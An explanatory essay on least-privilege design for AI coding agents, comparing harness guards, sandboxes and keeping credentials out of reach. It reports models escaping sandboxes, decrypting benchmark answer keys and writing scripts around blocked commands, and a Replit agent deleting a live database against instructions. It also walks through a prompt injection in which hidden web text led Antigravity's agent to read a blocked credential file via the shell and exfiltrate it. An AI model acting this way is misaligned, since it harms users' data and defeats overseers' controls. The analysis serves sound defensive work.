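# Least-privilege design for AI agents that can execute arbitrary code

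## Agents that run code, and two ways to secure them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it act as well as write. Coding agents are the most familiar kind. They read a project's files, change them, run the tests, and try again when the tests fail. They have to run code to do this. An agent that can run arbitrary code can do nearly everything that the person who started it could do on the same computer, including reading that person's passwords and sending them to a stranger.

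Least privilege is the long-standing principle of computer security that a program should get only the access its current task needs. Few engineers dispute that it applies to agents, but they disagree about how much weight to give it. Some expect the guards inside an agent's own software to fail one after another, so they would rather limit what the agent can reach, above all by keeping secrets away from it. Others put more trust in the guards, which are improving fast, and point out that an agent without real access is not much use.

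### How a coding agent works

A language model takes in and produces text, but it cannot open a file on its own. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, uses the word "harness" for the software around the model that provides tools and manages the text the model receives. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka describes Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same way, and thinks the harness helps explain why they can seem so much more capable than the same models in a chat window.

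Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, tool descriptions, any stored memory and the user's request, and the model returns text. If that text contains a tool call (a structured request to use a tool), the harness runs the tool, adds the result to a running list of messages, and sends the whole list back to the model. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a step limit. An agent fixing a failing test might repeat the loop a dozen times as it runs the test, reads the error, looks for the relevant file, edits it and runs the test again.

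A shell, the program that runs typed commands, gives an agent broader access than a tool that does one narrow job, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. Through the shell, the agent can start any other program on the machine, including one it has just written. As Anthropic's guide puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

Operating systems attach rights to user accounts. When a developer starts an agent and the agent starts a script, the script normally runs under the developer's account and can open whatever the developer can open. It also inherits the environment variables, which are named settings that each program passes on to the programs it starts. Developers often use these to store credentials (also called secrets), which are passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a service. If the developer's terminal holds the key to the company's cloud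 account, a test script that the agent launches gets a copy of that key, even if the test doesn't need it.

An agent's reach is everything its code can read, change, spend or contact. Its blast radius is the most damage the agent could do if everything meant to guide it failed.

### Why a rule about one tool leaves a gap

Harnesses come with permission rules, which allow a tool call, refuse it, or hold it until the user approves. Anthropic explains in its permissions guide for Claude Code that the harness enforces these rules, whereas prompt instructions only affect what the model tries to do.

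For example, a developer might keep a project's passwords in one file and add a rule that the agent may not read it. The harness blocks the request when the model calls the file-reading tool on that file. It also blocks the usual shell commands for displaying a file, which it recognises by name. But the agent can still get the passwords by writing and running a short Python script that opens the file. The harness allows this because the command it checks mentions only the script, and the operating system allows it because it checks the user's rights, which include reading the file.

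Anthropic documents this limit, stating that the rules do not cover "arbitrary subprocesses that read or write files indirectly". Even without an attacker, a test suite that loads its settings from the password file will open that file every time the agent runs the tests. Network rules have the same gap, since a rule that restricts the web-fetching tool to certain sites does not stop programs in the shell from contacting any other site.

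The harness's developers can partly close the gap with more rules. Claude Code already splits compound commands into their parts, checks the commands inside common wrappers, and in its manual mode asks the user about commands it cannot parse. But a programming language offers endless ways to open a file, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no general procedure can tell from a program's text whether it will ever open a particular one. An allow-list, which names the permitted actions and refuses everything else, does better in principle, but permission to run Python from a shell is permission to do whatever the Python code does. Anthropic's guide warns that a rule against a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code similarly notes that the file tools and the shell can reach the same files, and that a control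 on one does not automatically cover the other.

A sandbox is an environment, enforced by an operating system or a virtual machine, that confines running code. It checks access when a process tries to open a file, so the result doesn't depend on which program made the request or how the command was worded. Anthropic says in its sandboxing guide that the boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run".

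### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by source. One source is the user, who may mean harm or may run a destructive command without understanding it. Another is the model, which may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were running on so they could decrypt its answer key. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, but they are also better at getting around restrictions, especially ones that nobody thought to write down.

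The remaining source is an outside attacker, who can use conventional hacking or prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Prompt injection is possible because the agent's loop puts web pages and error messages into the same list of messages as the user's request, and the model can't reliably tell who wrote what. A harness can't just strip out every instruction that comes from elsewhere, because agents need to take direction from what they read, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. Tool documentation, for example, is outside text whose purpose is to change how the agent behaves.

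These sources overlap in practice. For example, an attacker can email an employee a harmless-looking prompt, and when the employee pastes it, the malicious instruction comes from the user.

Simon Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker plants instructions where the agent will read them, and the agent follows them, collects the private data, and sends it out, which is called exfiltration. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. Willison considers this the only reliable protection and thinks the outward channel is generally the easiest to remove. The usual method is egress control, which limits where code in the sandbox may send network traffic.

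A coding agent with an unrestricted shell has the whole trifecta from the start. It can read the developer's files, it processes packages and web pages written by strangers, and it can access the network. However, an agent can also do great harm without sending data anywhere, for example by deleting a production database. The test doesn't cover accidental damage of this sort, which Willison treats as a separate problem.

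### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Most of the ideas in this debate date from when people worried about many users sharing one computer. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for such machines. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They saw its main benefit as limiting the damage from an accident or error. The principle also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone raises a question about misuse of a privilege.

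Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. The password file in the example above was exposed because the harness checked some routes to the file but left another open. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, also applies to this example. Under this principle, a system refuses access by default and lists what is permitted. A mistake in that list tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may never be noticed in normal use.

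The privilege level at which the check runs also matters. In an operating system, the kernel has more privilege than the programs it checks. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source OpenClaw-type agents, which act as personal assistants with access to a user's files, mail and accounts. In all four, the file-access control ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who takes over that code is well placed to tamper with the control. The study excluded coding agents on the grounds that their environments are more tightly controlled, so its result may not fully apply to them.

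The idea of the confused deputy comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its staff had given a compiler (a program that translates code) permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

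Hardy noted that the faulty code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone later gave the compiler an extra right. He considered the obvious repairs and found none adequate. The compiler could check for the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the check whenever a new one was added. In his view, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own special licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given request. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies an object and grants access to it. A user who holds no capability for the billing file then cannot pass one to the compiler.

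An agent is in the compiler's position because it holds the user's authority while it processes text from strangers. With prompt injection, a stranger can make the agent use the user's rights to open a file the stranger chose. The agent's position is worse because it reads free text, in which data and requests look alike, whereas the compiler received the file name in a slot reserved for file names.

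Least privilege needs some adjustment for agents. In its current form, an agent must have only the abilities it needs for its present task and context, those abilities must change as the task changes, and any wider access must be explicitly authorised. This prevents an agent from inheriting broad permissions at deployment. These requirements are much harder to meet than the 1975 version. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, and it writes its programs as it goes.

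They give the example of an agent that has to comment on one issue in a project tracker. It should be able only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change, but by then the agent's context contains text that outsiders may have written, which could influence the choice of new permissions. Wiping the context would be secure but would lose the work so far. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial solution, in which a long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and creates a short-lived agent for each task, with only the data that task requires. In this design, a component that learns still has to decide what the task requires, and it can get that wrong.

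### Chance and damage

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the chance of a failure, p, and the damage that failure could do, D. The expected loss is R = p × D.

Hardening makes the controls on an agent harder to defeat while its reach stays the same, which lowers p. It includes better permission rules, human approval, automatic reviewers and model-layer defences, which are the training, prompts and classifiers that change what an agent tends to do. Limiting reach lowers D by removing things from the agent's reach, so that a hijacked or mistaken agent has less to misuse.

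Suppose that each month an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obeying a hostile instruction, and that it holds a key that a thief could use to run up a $1 million bill. The expected loss is $1,000 a month. Guards that are ten times better reduce it to $100. If the developer instead keeps the same guards but replaces the key with one that has a $500 spending limit, the expected loss falls to 50 cents. The example favors limiting reach because it assumes that the agent can do its job on $500.

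The case for hardening begins with that assumption. Anthropic writes that a coding agent is of limited use without access to the user's files, shell and network, and that more is lost by not deploying agents as they become able to do the work of a person or a team. A year before it wrote this, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now gives Claude that access routinely and says its developers are more productive as a result.

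Guards against prompt injection have become much better. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. In August 2026, Willison reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models with an automatic reviewer, in a test Anthropic had commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below roughly 0.4% with 95% confidence. They came from only 72 scenarios, so the real uncertainty is larger, but the result is still strong.

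People who prefer to limit an agent's reach can accept all of this. The programmer Mario Zechner built his coding agent, Pi, without internal guards, but others can keep guards as a supplement. The main argument for limiting reach is that attackers can try repeatedly. If an attack works with probability p and the attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A guard that stops 99% of attacks therefore has about a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 100 attempts. This is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security. The Gray Swan figures show a milder effect, with attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeding around 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Withholding a key from the agent prevents it from leaking that key, however many times an attacker tries.

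Anthropic itself says that model-layer defences affect only what an agent tends to do, not what it is able to do. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a hardware feature that stops a processor from running anything in memory marked as data. Other defences can build on that feature because it works every time, and they ask what anyone could build on a version that worked only with some probability. They regard hardening a component as valuable but rarely enough by itself. Human approval is no more reliable, because people tire of giving it. Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of its permission prompts.

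Willison would like independent confirmation of the 720 failed attempts. He doubts that any reviewer could catch a malicious package whose installation looks like a normal part of setting up a project. He has decided to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Changing one factor can change the other. Anthropic reports that its safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of failure (p), while the potential damage (D) has grown because models are becoming more capable and people are giving them more access. Some of that extra access is a result of the better safeguards, so lowering p can raise D. Reducing D can also raise p, because a developer who puts an agent inside a tight boundary can let it run unattended and without approvals.

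### Absent, or walled off

"Keep secrets away from the agent" can mean leaving them out of the agent's environment, so that no code running there can find them. It can also mean keeping them in the environment but blocking the agent's access, in which case they are safe only if the block holds.

Claude Code's sandbox offers both methods, according to Anthropic's guide. A user can block a credential file from being read, so the file stays on disk but the operating system stops any sandboxed process from opening it. A user can also have the harness delete an environment variable before each sandboxed command starts, so the command's own environment doesn't contain the secret.

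Or the user can mask the credential. The sandboxed command then gets a placeholder, and a credential proxy, a service outside the sandbox, substitutes the real value when a request goes to an approved destination. The agent never holds the credential, so an attacker cannot steal it from the agent and use it later. But the proxy will still authenticate the agent's requests, so a hijacked agent can do whatever those requests permit until the session ends.

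The sandbox is off by default. Once turned on, it still lets commands read most of the computer, including credential files, because it protects only the secrets that the user lists. It covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools, which follow the permission rules. Blocking a file only in the sandbox's settings therefore doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it, whereas a permission rule against reading the file also applies inside the sandbox. If a user masks part of a file by describing what the secret looks like, and the description matches nothing, the sandbox on Linux leaves the whole file readable by default, where Saltzer and Schroeder would have blocked access.

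If an agent must be able to read a secret, the developer can at least limit the damage if it leaks. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. The service provider enforces these limits, so nothing the agent runs on the developer's machine can remove them.

Keeping a credential out of the agent's reach protects it better than hardening does, but this separation is seldom complete. If the work needs a credential, something has to hold it. A proxy outside the sandbox can do so, but the credential stays out of reach only while the sandbox contains the agent's code. The sandbox is itself software, which can be breached. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that in penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems of their day, users had always been able to write programs that obtained information they had no right to. Limiting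 reach therefore also depends on hardening the sandbox boundary.

Supporters of a boundary can fairly argue that it is easier to harden than an agent. It applies a fixed rule to each access and does not have to judge the intent behind a piece of text. It can also be small. Saltzer and Schroeder put simplicity first in their list of design principles because flaws that allow unwanted access do not show up in normal use, so someone has to find them by reading the code line by line. But they also described protection as a wall with a guarded door, and a useful agent needs many doors, including one for each folder it may write to, each site it may contact, and each request its proxy will sign.

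## Pi: a coding agent built without internal guards

Pi is an open-source coding agent that gives a language model a shell with almost no restrictions. The programmer Mario Zechner wrote it in 2025. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025), Zechner explained that he was mainly annoyed that other harnesses kept changing and put text into the model's context that he couldn't inspect. He also thought their security measures were mostly for show, so he left them out of Pi.

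### Four tools and no permission prompts

By default, the model has four tools, which read files, write files, edit files, and run shell commands. The loop has no step limit and continues until the model stops calling tools. Pi doesn't ask the user to approve file operations or commands, and no second model checks commands for malicious content. Everything runs with the full rights of the user who started Pi. Zechner calls this "YOLO mode", programmers' slang for running an agent without approvals.

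A user can start Pi with only the tools that read and search files, so the agent can't change anything or run commands. Zechner mentions this option for planning work, but predicts that the user "won't be happy with that".

Pi also powers the agent in OpenClaw, a personal assistant, according to AI Engineer. The design therefore reaches people who have never heard of Pi and who connect the agent to their messages as well as their code.

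Zechner has changed his mind about some of the features he left out. In 2025 he wrote that Pi would never support MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. By November 2026 Pi had built-in MCP support, as Bader notes in *Pi*, but it still has no permission system.

### The argument against guards

Zechner gives his reasons in a few sentences. He calls the security measures in other coding agents "mostly security theater", meaning that they look protective but protect little. Once an agent can write and run code, he writes, "it's pretty much game over", and adding guards becomes a game of whack-a-mole. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

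1. Code can do whatever any single tool can do.
2. Each guard covers only the routes that its developers named.
3. A list of forbidden actions has to be complete, whereas an attacker needs only one gap.
4. An attacker, or an agent that a guard has blocked, can try again.

Pi has no tool for fetching web pages, but its agent can fetch them through the shell. Code can replace a tool in this way only if it has the same rights as the tool. It does when Pi runs directly on a developer's computer, but not when a harness sends the agent's code to run in a separate sandbox, which Willison (2026) calls an external sandbox. The harness can then hold a key that the code cannot read.

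Many guards cover only specific routes to an action. One third-party package for Pi blocks a set of destructive shell commands, but its *Security Policy* states that it covers neither the file tools nor another tool that runs scripts directly. The developers call the package a "guardrail and tripwire". Tauren, a tool that works with Pi extensions, limits editing, but its *Security, Privacy, and Trust* warns that these limits don't block shell commands.

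Pi has a guard of its own with similar gaps. It asks the user whether to trust a project before it loads the project's extensions, which could otherwise run code at startup. But it loads the project's instruction files regardless of the answer, unless the user has disabled them. In November 2026 the developers also fixed a bug that made Pi ignore a saved refusal for some projects, according to Releasebot's *Earendil Works Release Notes* (2026).

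An operating-system sandbox is one of two kinds of control that don't fit the premise, because it can block an action without recognising the route the agent takes. Luke Hinds, who created the software-signing system Sigstore, agrees with Zechner that application-layer guards fail as security boundaries. But in Resilient Cyber's *Your AI agent is running as root*, he proposes that the operating system's kernel enforce the limits. Zechner's phrase "security theater" doesn't distinguish such sandboxes from permission prompts, although Claude Code includes both.

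The other exception is an automatic reviewer, a model that judges each proposed action. It can flag a method nobody thought to list, though it will misjudge some actions. On several plans, Anthropic's Claude Code now starts in a mode where such a reviewer decides most approvals.

Hardy had much the same objection to giving his compiler a list of protected files. Such a list needs to be complete when an opponent is looking for gaps, but completeness matters less when an agent has made a mistake.

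In February 2026, Zechner and Armin Ronacher, a co-founder of the company that now owns Pi, discussed retries in a joint interview, Syntax's *Pi*, and pointed out that better models make prompt injection more expensive. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs the attacker c, the expected cost of one success is c/p. At $1 per attempt, a guard that raises the expected number of attempts from 50 to 500 raises the cost of a success from $50 to $500, and attackers will stop pursuing targets worth less than that.

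But some successful attacks have lasting effects. An OpenClaw user can give a new contact access through a messaging app, and an attacker who gets onto the trusted list once can then give the agent orders indefinitely. That may be worth five hundred attempts. The calculation also holds only if failed attempts go unnoticed. If a guard alerts the user to the first failure, the user can stop the attack before a later attempt succeeds.

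The premises show that nobody should rely on rules inside the harness to stop an attacker whose code runs with the user's permissions. They don't show that such rules are worthless, or that a harness is better without them. To support those claims, Zechner adds that everybody who wants to get work done runs agents without approvals anyway.

This is partly true. In 12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics*, a developer admits to switching off Claude Code's prompts after pressing Enter for what felt like the ten millionth time, and fears that the agent will one day erase the whole computer. Willison, who warns against turning the prompts off, says the agent feels like a completely different product without them. But this complaint is about how tiresome the prompts are, which is a separate problem from attackers bypassing a guard. A guard that interrupted people less often would answer the complaint without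 being any harder to bypass.

### Zechner's doubts about limiting reach

Zechner is just as pessimistic about network restrictions. He writes that the only way to prevent exfiltration would be to cut off all network access where the agent's code runs, and that this "makes the agent mostly useless". He says a list of approved domains "can also be worked around through other means", but doesn't name any. Anyone who accepts his whole argument therefore has as much reason to doubt egress control as to doubt permission prompts.

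An agent without network access can still edit code and run tests if the packages are already installed, so "mostly useless" is too strong, though it can't install new packages or look up documentation online. Pi's own documentation now recommends restricting network access when commands don't need it. Zechner's objection to approved domains is stronger, since a site that accepts uploads can receive stolen data as well as legitimate files. An allow-list still leaves an attacker with fewer places to send the data.

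Zechner also doesn't discuss removing the private data, although access to it is one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. He cites Willison, but his own list is reading data, executing code and network access. He writes that nobody can make that combination safe, so Pi "just gives in". But the user can often limit the data available to the agent, for example by keeping a production key out of its environment.

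This works better for credentials than for other private data. An agent has to read a project's source code to work on it, so the user can't protect confidential code by withholding it. Zechner's worry about the network still applies to such data.

In the Syntax interview, one of the guests raised a similar objection to a more ambitious defence, a Google design called CaMeL. As described there, one model decides from the user's request what to do and who will receive the result, while another model reads the untrusted documents. An instruction hidden in a document can't change the recipient because the first model has already chosen it. The guest considered this useless for coding agents because they have to act on what they read. He compared the problem to reading a choose-your-own-adventure book, where the reader can't make all the decisions before opening it. An error message, for example,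 often determines what a coding agent should do next.

### Accidents and attackers

A guard that is weak against attackers can still prevent many accidents. An attacker looks for gaps in the guard, but an agent that makes an honest mistake usually doesn't. If it deletes the wrong folder, it does so with an ordinary command that even a short list of forbidden actions is likely to include.

In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. No attacker was involved, and the user had repeatedly told the agent to leave the system unchanged. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, this instruction was only text, which the model could ignore, and the same credential gave access to both the development and the live database. A simple check in code might well have stopped the agent. A credential that worked only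 on the development copy would have protected the live database even if the agent had found a way around the check.

Approval prompts also help with accidents. The software company Software Mansion argues in its guide to agents that the prompts improve security without reducing what the agent can do. But they are inconvenient, because nobody can leave the agent to work alone for long.

The distinction is less clear when an agent is persistent. An agent trying to finish its task may treat a refusal as an error to work around, and write a script to do what the blocked command would have done. It is testing the guard much as an attacker would, but without hostile intent. The *Security Policy* for the Pi package warns that a "determined or adversarial model" can get around its rules. A guard that mainly catches simple mistakes will also become less useful as models improve and make fewer of them.

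### What Pi's developers advise

Zechner took Pi to the company Earendil in April 2026 (Zechner, *I've sold out*, 2026). He has since put his view of guards more mildly, arguing in the conference talk *Building pi in a World of Slop* (2026) that repeatedly confirming shell commands isn't a sufficient security model for everyone, and that users should build controls to suit their own needs.

The documentation goes further towards least privilege than his 2025 post did. *Run Pi safely* says that "safety comes from limiting the files, credentials, processes, and network services" the agent can access. It recommends keeping credentials out of the agent's environment where possible, and otherwise using narrowly scoped, short-lived ones. It also warns that watching the agent work and reviewing its changes afterwards do not create a security boundary.

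Because of this position, Pi's developers generally don't treat prompt injection or the lack of a sandbox as a security bug unless someone shows that it gives access the local user didn't already have. Since Pi has no permission prompts, nobody can report a way around them. Products that promise more protection will tend to have more published flaws, so comparing products by that number would make Pi look safer than it is.

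Pi's developers describe four ways to limit what the agent can reach. One uses an ordinary container, an isolated environment that shares the computer's operating-system kernel but can access only the files the user exposes to it. The methods differ in where they keep the key Pi uses to pay for its language model.

| Method | What runs inside the boundary | Where the model provider's key is |
|---|---|---|
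| Plain Docker container | All of Pi | Inside, where other processes can read it |
| Docker Sandboxes | All of Pi | On the user's computer; a credential proxy swaps it in for a placeholder |
| OpenShell | All of Pi | Outside, if the user sets up the routing |
| Gondolin | The built-in tools and the user's own shell commands | On the user's computer, but visible inside if it is in an environment variable |

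The plain container is the simplest to set up and protects the rest of the user's files. However, a hijacked agent can read the provider key and, if the network is open, send it out. The other methods can avoid this, but the user can easily undo their protection. For example, logging in to a model provider from inside Docker Sandboxes writes a real credential into the sandbox. With Gondolin, extension tools still run on the user's computer unless their developers route them into the virtual machine.

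A user told to "run it in a container" therefore has a lot of work to do. The developer in *Agentics* describes the choice as "Easy, powerful, secure. Pick two", and says that building an isolated service for agents can take a month. The developer's company runs its agents on disposable virtual machines and keeps the real keys on a separate proxy. The company also sells this setup, so it has an interest in making the job sound hard.

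Some users sandbox Pi themselves. For example, rewiring's *Sandboxing a bot* describes how to build a container that holds little beyond the tools the agent commonly needs. Others can start from ready-made setups. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, has published an example for Pi, and NVIDIA's *Pi Support and Security* describes a managed version that is still a release candidate.

In *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review*, the developer ptgamr describes finding a container awkward for projects that themselves depend on Docker or on other services running on the developer's computer. Giving the agent access to those services would partly undo the container's isolation. The developer instead ran Pi directly on the computer and added permission rules, an operating-system sandbox and an automatic reviewer, rebuilding much of what Zechner had left out.

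## Google Antigravity: a file rule that covered one tool and not another

Google's coding tool Antigravity, released on November 18, 2025, included several of the guards that Zechner had left out of Pi. It limited which files the agent could open and which sites its browser could visit, and it could ask the user to approve commands. About a week later, the security firm PromptArmor showed that one poisoned web page could make the agent leak credentials and source code despite all of these guards. The attack was a demonstration, and no real user's data was stolen in it.

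### Two sensible rules

Developers often keep a project's credentials in a settings file, and they usually add that file to the project's ignore list, which tells Git what to leave out of the shared history. By default, the file tools that Antigravity gave its agent would not open anything on this list. This makes sense because a file too sensitive to share with colleagues is probably too sensitive for an agent to read.

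In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a user asks the agent to connect an app to a business-software product and gives it a link to an online guide. The guide contains instructions, in text too small for a person to notice, to collect code and credentials and send them to a web address. The agent tries to open the credential file with its file tool, but a rule blocks it. It then reads the file through the shell, which the rule doesn't cover.

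The model found this route by itself. Willison quotes its reasoning that its file tools were blocked but that the shell works at a different level. An attacker therefore didn't need to know anything about Antigravity's file rule and only had to give the agent a reason to read the file.

The other rule covered the browser. According to Google's *Allowlist / Denylist*, Google keeps a list of dangerous sites on its servers, and the user's computer holds a list of trusted ones. The browser prompts the user before opening a site that is on neither list. If it can't reach Google's server, it denies access, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommend. But the default list of trusted sites included one where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. The agent could deliver the stolen data just by opening a page there, without the browser prompting the user.

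Human approval didn't help either. PromptArmor had accepted the settings that Antigravity recommended during setup, which let the agent decide when to ask for approval of a plan or a command. This left the decision to the hijacked model. A user who was watching could have stopped it, but Antigravity's main screen lets people run several agents in the background and check on them later.

The file rule failed whenever the agent used the shell, and the browser rule failed whenever the data went to a site on the list. Neither failure was random, so a second or third guard of the same kind would have added little. Engineers often defend stacking guards by calculating that if three independent guards each miss one attack in ten, all three will miss the same attack only once in a thousand, but that calculation doesn't apply to failures like these.

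Each rule did what its developers intended, but neither covered every route to the thing it protected. The browser rule was incomplete even apart from the bad entry on its list. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes how data could also leave through a page-reading tool that needed no approval and through images the agent displayed in its replies. PromptArmor found three weaknesses that didn't involve the browser tools, though some may be the same as those Embrace The Red describes.

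### Google's response

Google already warned users about data theft when they first opened Antigravity. PromptArmor took this as a sign that Google knew of the risk, and published its findings without first reporting the problem privately.

Google also kept a public list of known issues, which were ineligible for its bug bounties. *Forced Descent* (2025), the security firm Mindgard's account of a separate flaw in Antigravity, quotes the list, which describes the agent as cautious about opening sensitive files but adds that "there's no enforcement". On November 25, Google widened the entry on data theft from one route to several. The list still didn't cover the browser agent, which had carried the data out in PromptArmor's demonstration.

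Publishing such a list helps customers decide what to keep away from the product, but it can also make a company too quick to dismiss a new report. Google closed Mindgard's report as a known issue, then reopened it when Mindgard objected that neither entry on the list described the flaw.

### What has changed in Antigravity

Google later added a sandbox for the agent's shell commands, enforced by the operating system's kernel. According to DeepakNess in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*, it came to macOS first and was off by default. When a user turned it on, the shell, which the model had used to get around the file rule, could no longer open files on the project's main ignore list.

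This soon caused trouble, because developers put many things on an ignore list that aren't secret. Installed packages, for example, go there because they are large and easy to download again. On Google's forum, UglyBagOfMostlyWater complained in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)* that the sandbox stopped the agent from running the project's own copy of Python, and resorted to disabling the ignore list between commits. The sandbox blocked ignored files even when the user had explicitly allowed the agent's file tools to read them, so the two controls still didn't match, though the shell was now the stricter one. The sandbox also didn't check the ignore lists that some projects keep in subfolders.

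A more serious mismatch appeared in Secure Mode, then Antigravity's strictest setting, which ran shell commands in a sandbox and limited their network access. Pillar Security found that a built-in file-search tool ran before these protections applied, and that an attacker could use it to run their own code. "The security boundary that Secure Mode enforces simply never sees this call," its researcher Dan Lisichkin wrote, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*. This was the reverse of the November gap, in which the control covered the built-in tools but not the shell. Pillar reported the flaw on January 6, 2026, and Google paid a bounty and patched it on February 28.

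Google has kept adding controls since. In June 2026, it made the agent ask for confirmation before entering certain sensitive folders in strict mode, according to a reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a permissions menu beside the message box in October and, in November, a request for approval before the browser agent downloads a file. The user still has to choose the safer settings, at least according to Andy_Wu1, who found "Full access" selected on a fresh installation (*Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*). Andy_Wu1 wanted to use the sandbox, but the agent froze whenever it ran a command there. Google's staff could not reproduce the fault.

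The original gap may not have closed entirely. By mid-2026 the command-line version of Antigravity had a rule to ask before reading credential files, but xfox reported in *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission* that the agent had read one without asking. Google's staff tried to reproduce this and got the permission request every time. xfox then posted a small test project containing a script that loads the credential file when it runs. If the agent got the contents by running that script, a rule on the file-reading tool would not have applied. Nobody in the discussion confirmed this explanation, and the report comes from only one user.

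### Claude Code before the trust prompt

Claude Code had related flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's own files take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project.

In the most direct case, a developer downloads a project to review someone's proposed changes. The project's settings file contains a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran the attacker's command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the other two cases, the harness also processed something from the folder too early.

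In the direct case, the harness ran the command without involving the model, so training the model to resist prompt injection would have made no difference. Antigravity's file rule missed a route and Claude Code's trust check came too late, so neither provided complete mediation.

Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code read or act on the project's settings only after the user accepts the trust prompt. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

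The fix makes the user's decision count, but users can still decide badly. Somebody who wants to work on a project has a strong reason to trust it. Mindgard points out that Antigravity's agent never finished loading if the user declined, whereas the ordinary code editor on which Google built Antigravity keeps most of its features. Most users will agree to trust a stranger's files if the alternative is not using the product.

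### Ordinary bugs, or more to come

All of these could reasonably be treated as ordinary bugs. Antigravity was a week old when PromptArmor published. Embrace The Red found five flaws in it and called them "relatively simple bug fixes" from a technical point of view. Google fixed the Secure Mode flaw in under eight weeks, and one change of order fixed all three of Anthropic's bugs. New software often has such flaws, and researchers look hardest at newly released products.

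But some of these bugs were already known. Google had built Antigravity on code licensed from another coding tool, Windsurf, and Embrace The Red had reported several of the same weaknesses to Windsurf in May 2025. Antigravity still had them, even though the fixes were simple. The Secure Mode flaw also weakens the optimistic reading, because it appeared in the setting a cautious user would have chosen.

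Whether such flaws recur depends on whether rules are attached to tools or to resources. Antigravity's file rule was attached to a tool, so it limited only that tool. A rule attached to a resource, such as a file, applies to any program that tries to access it. Suppose a harness has 12 tools and 5 protected files. If each tool does its own checking, developers must get 60 combinations right, and a thirteenth tool adds 5 more. If every file request passes through one checkpoint, they need 5 rules regardless of the number of tools.

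A careful developer can get much of this benefit inside the harness by sending all the built-in tools through the same check, since there are few enough to review one by one. This can prevent flaws like the one in Secure Mode and the three in Claude Code, which should become rare with enough care and testing.

That check can't cover the shell, because file requests from programs started there don't pass through the harness. The sceptics are right that a file rule enforced only in the harness will keep failing as long as the agent has a shell with the user's permissions.

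The operating system can supply the checkpoint. Cognition's coding agent Devin has an optional sandbox in which the operating system enforces the user's rules against reading specific files, so one rule can cover both the file tools and the shell. Not all sandboxes do this. Kilo's *Sandboxing* states that its sandbox leaves file reading unrestricted, so it would not have stopped Antigravity's agent from opening the credential file. It does block network access from the agent's commands by default. The sandbox in the code editor Zed applies to the terminal and web-fetching tools, but not to extensions. Pillar Security adds that a sandbox that blocks only the items on a list will miss anything the list omits.

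### What would have protected the credentials

PromptArmor's attack took two things, the keys to a cloud account and some private source code. The possible remedies protect them differently.

| Change | Cloud keys | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system blocks the credential file for every program the agent starts | Safe | Stolen |
| The keys are nowhere in the agent's environment | Safe | Stolen |
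| The keys belong to a test account with a spending limit | Stolen, but worth little | Stolen |
| The logging site is not on the browser's list | Safe unless the agent uses another way out | Safe unless the agent uses another way out |

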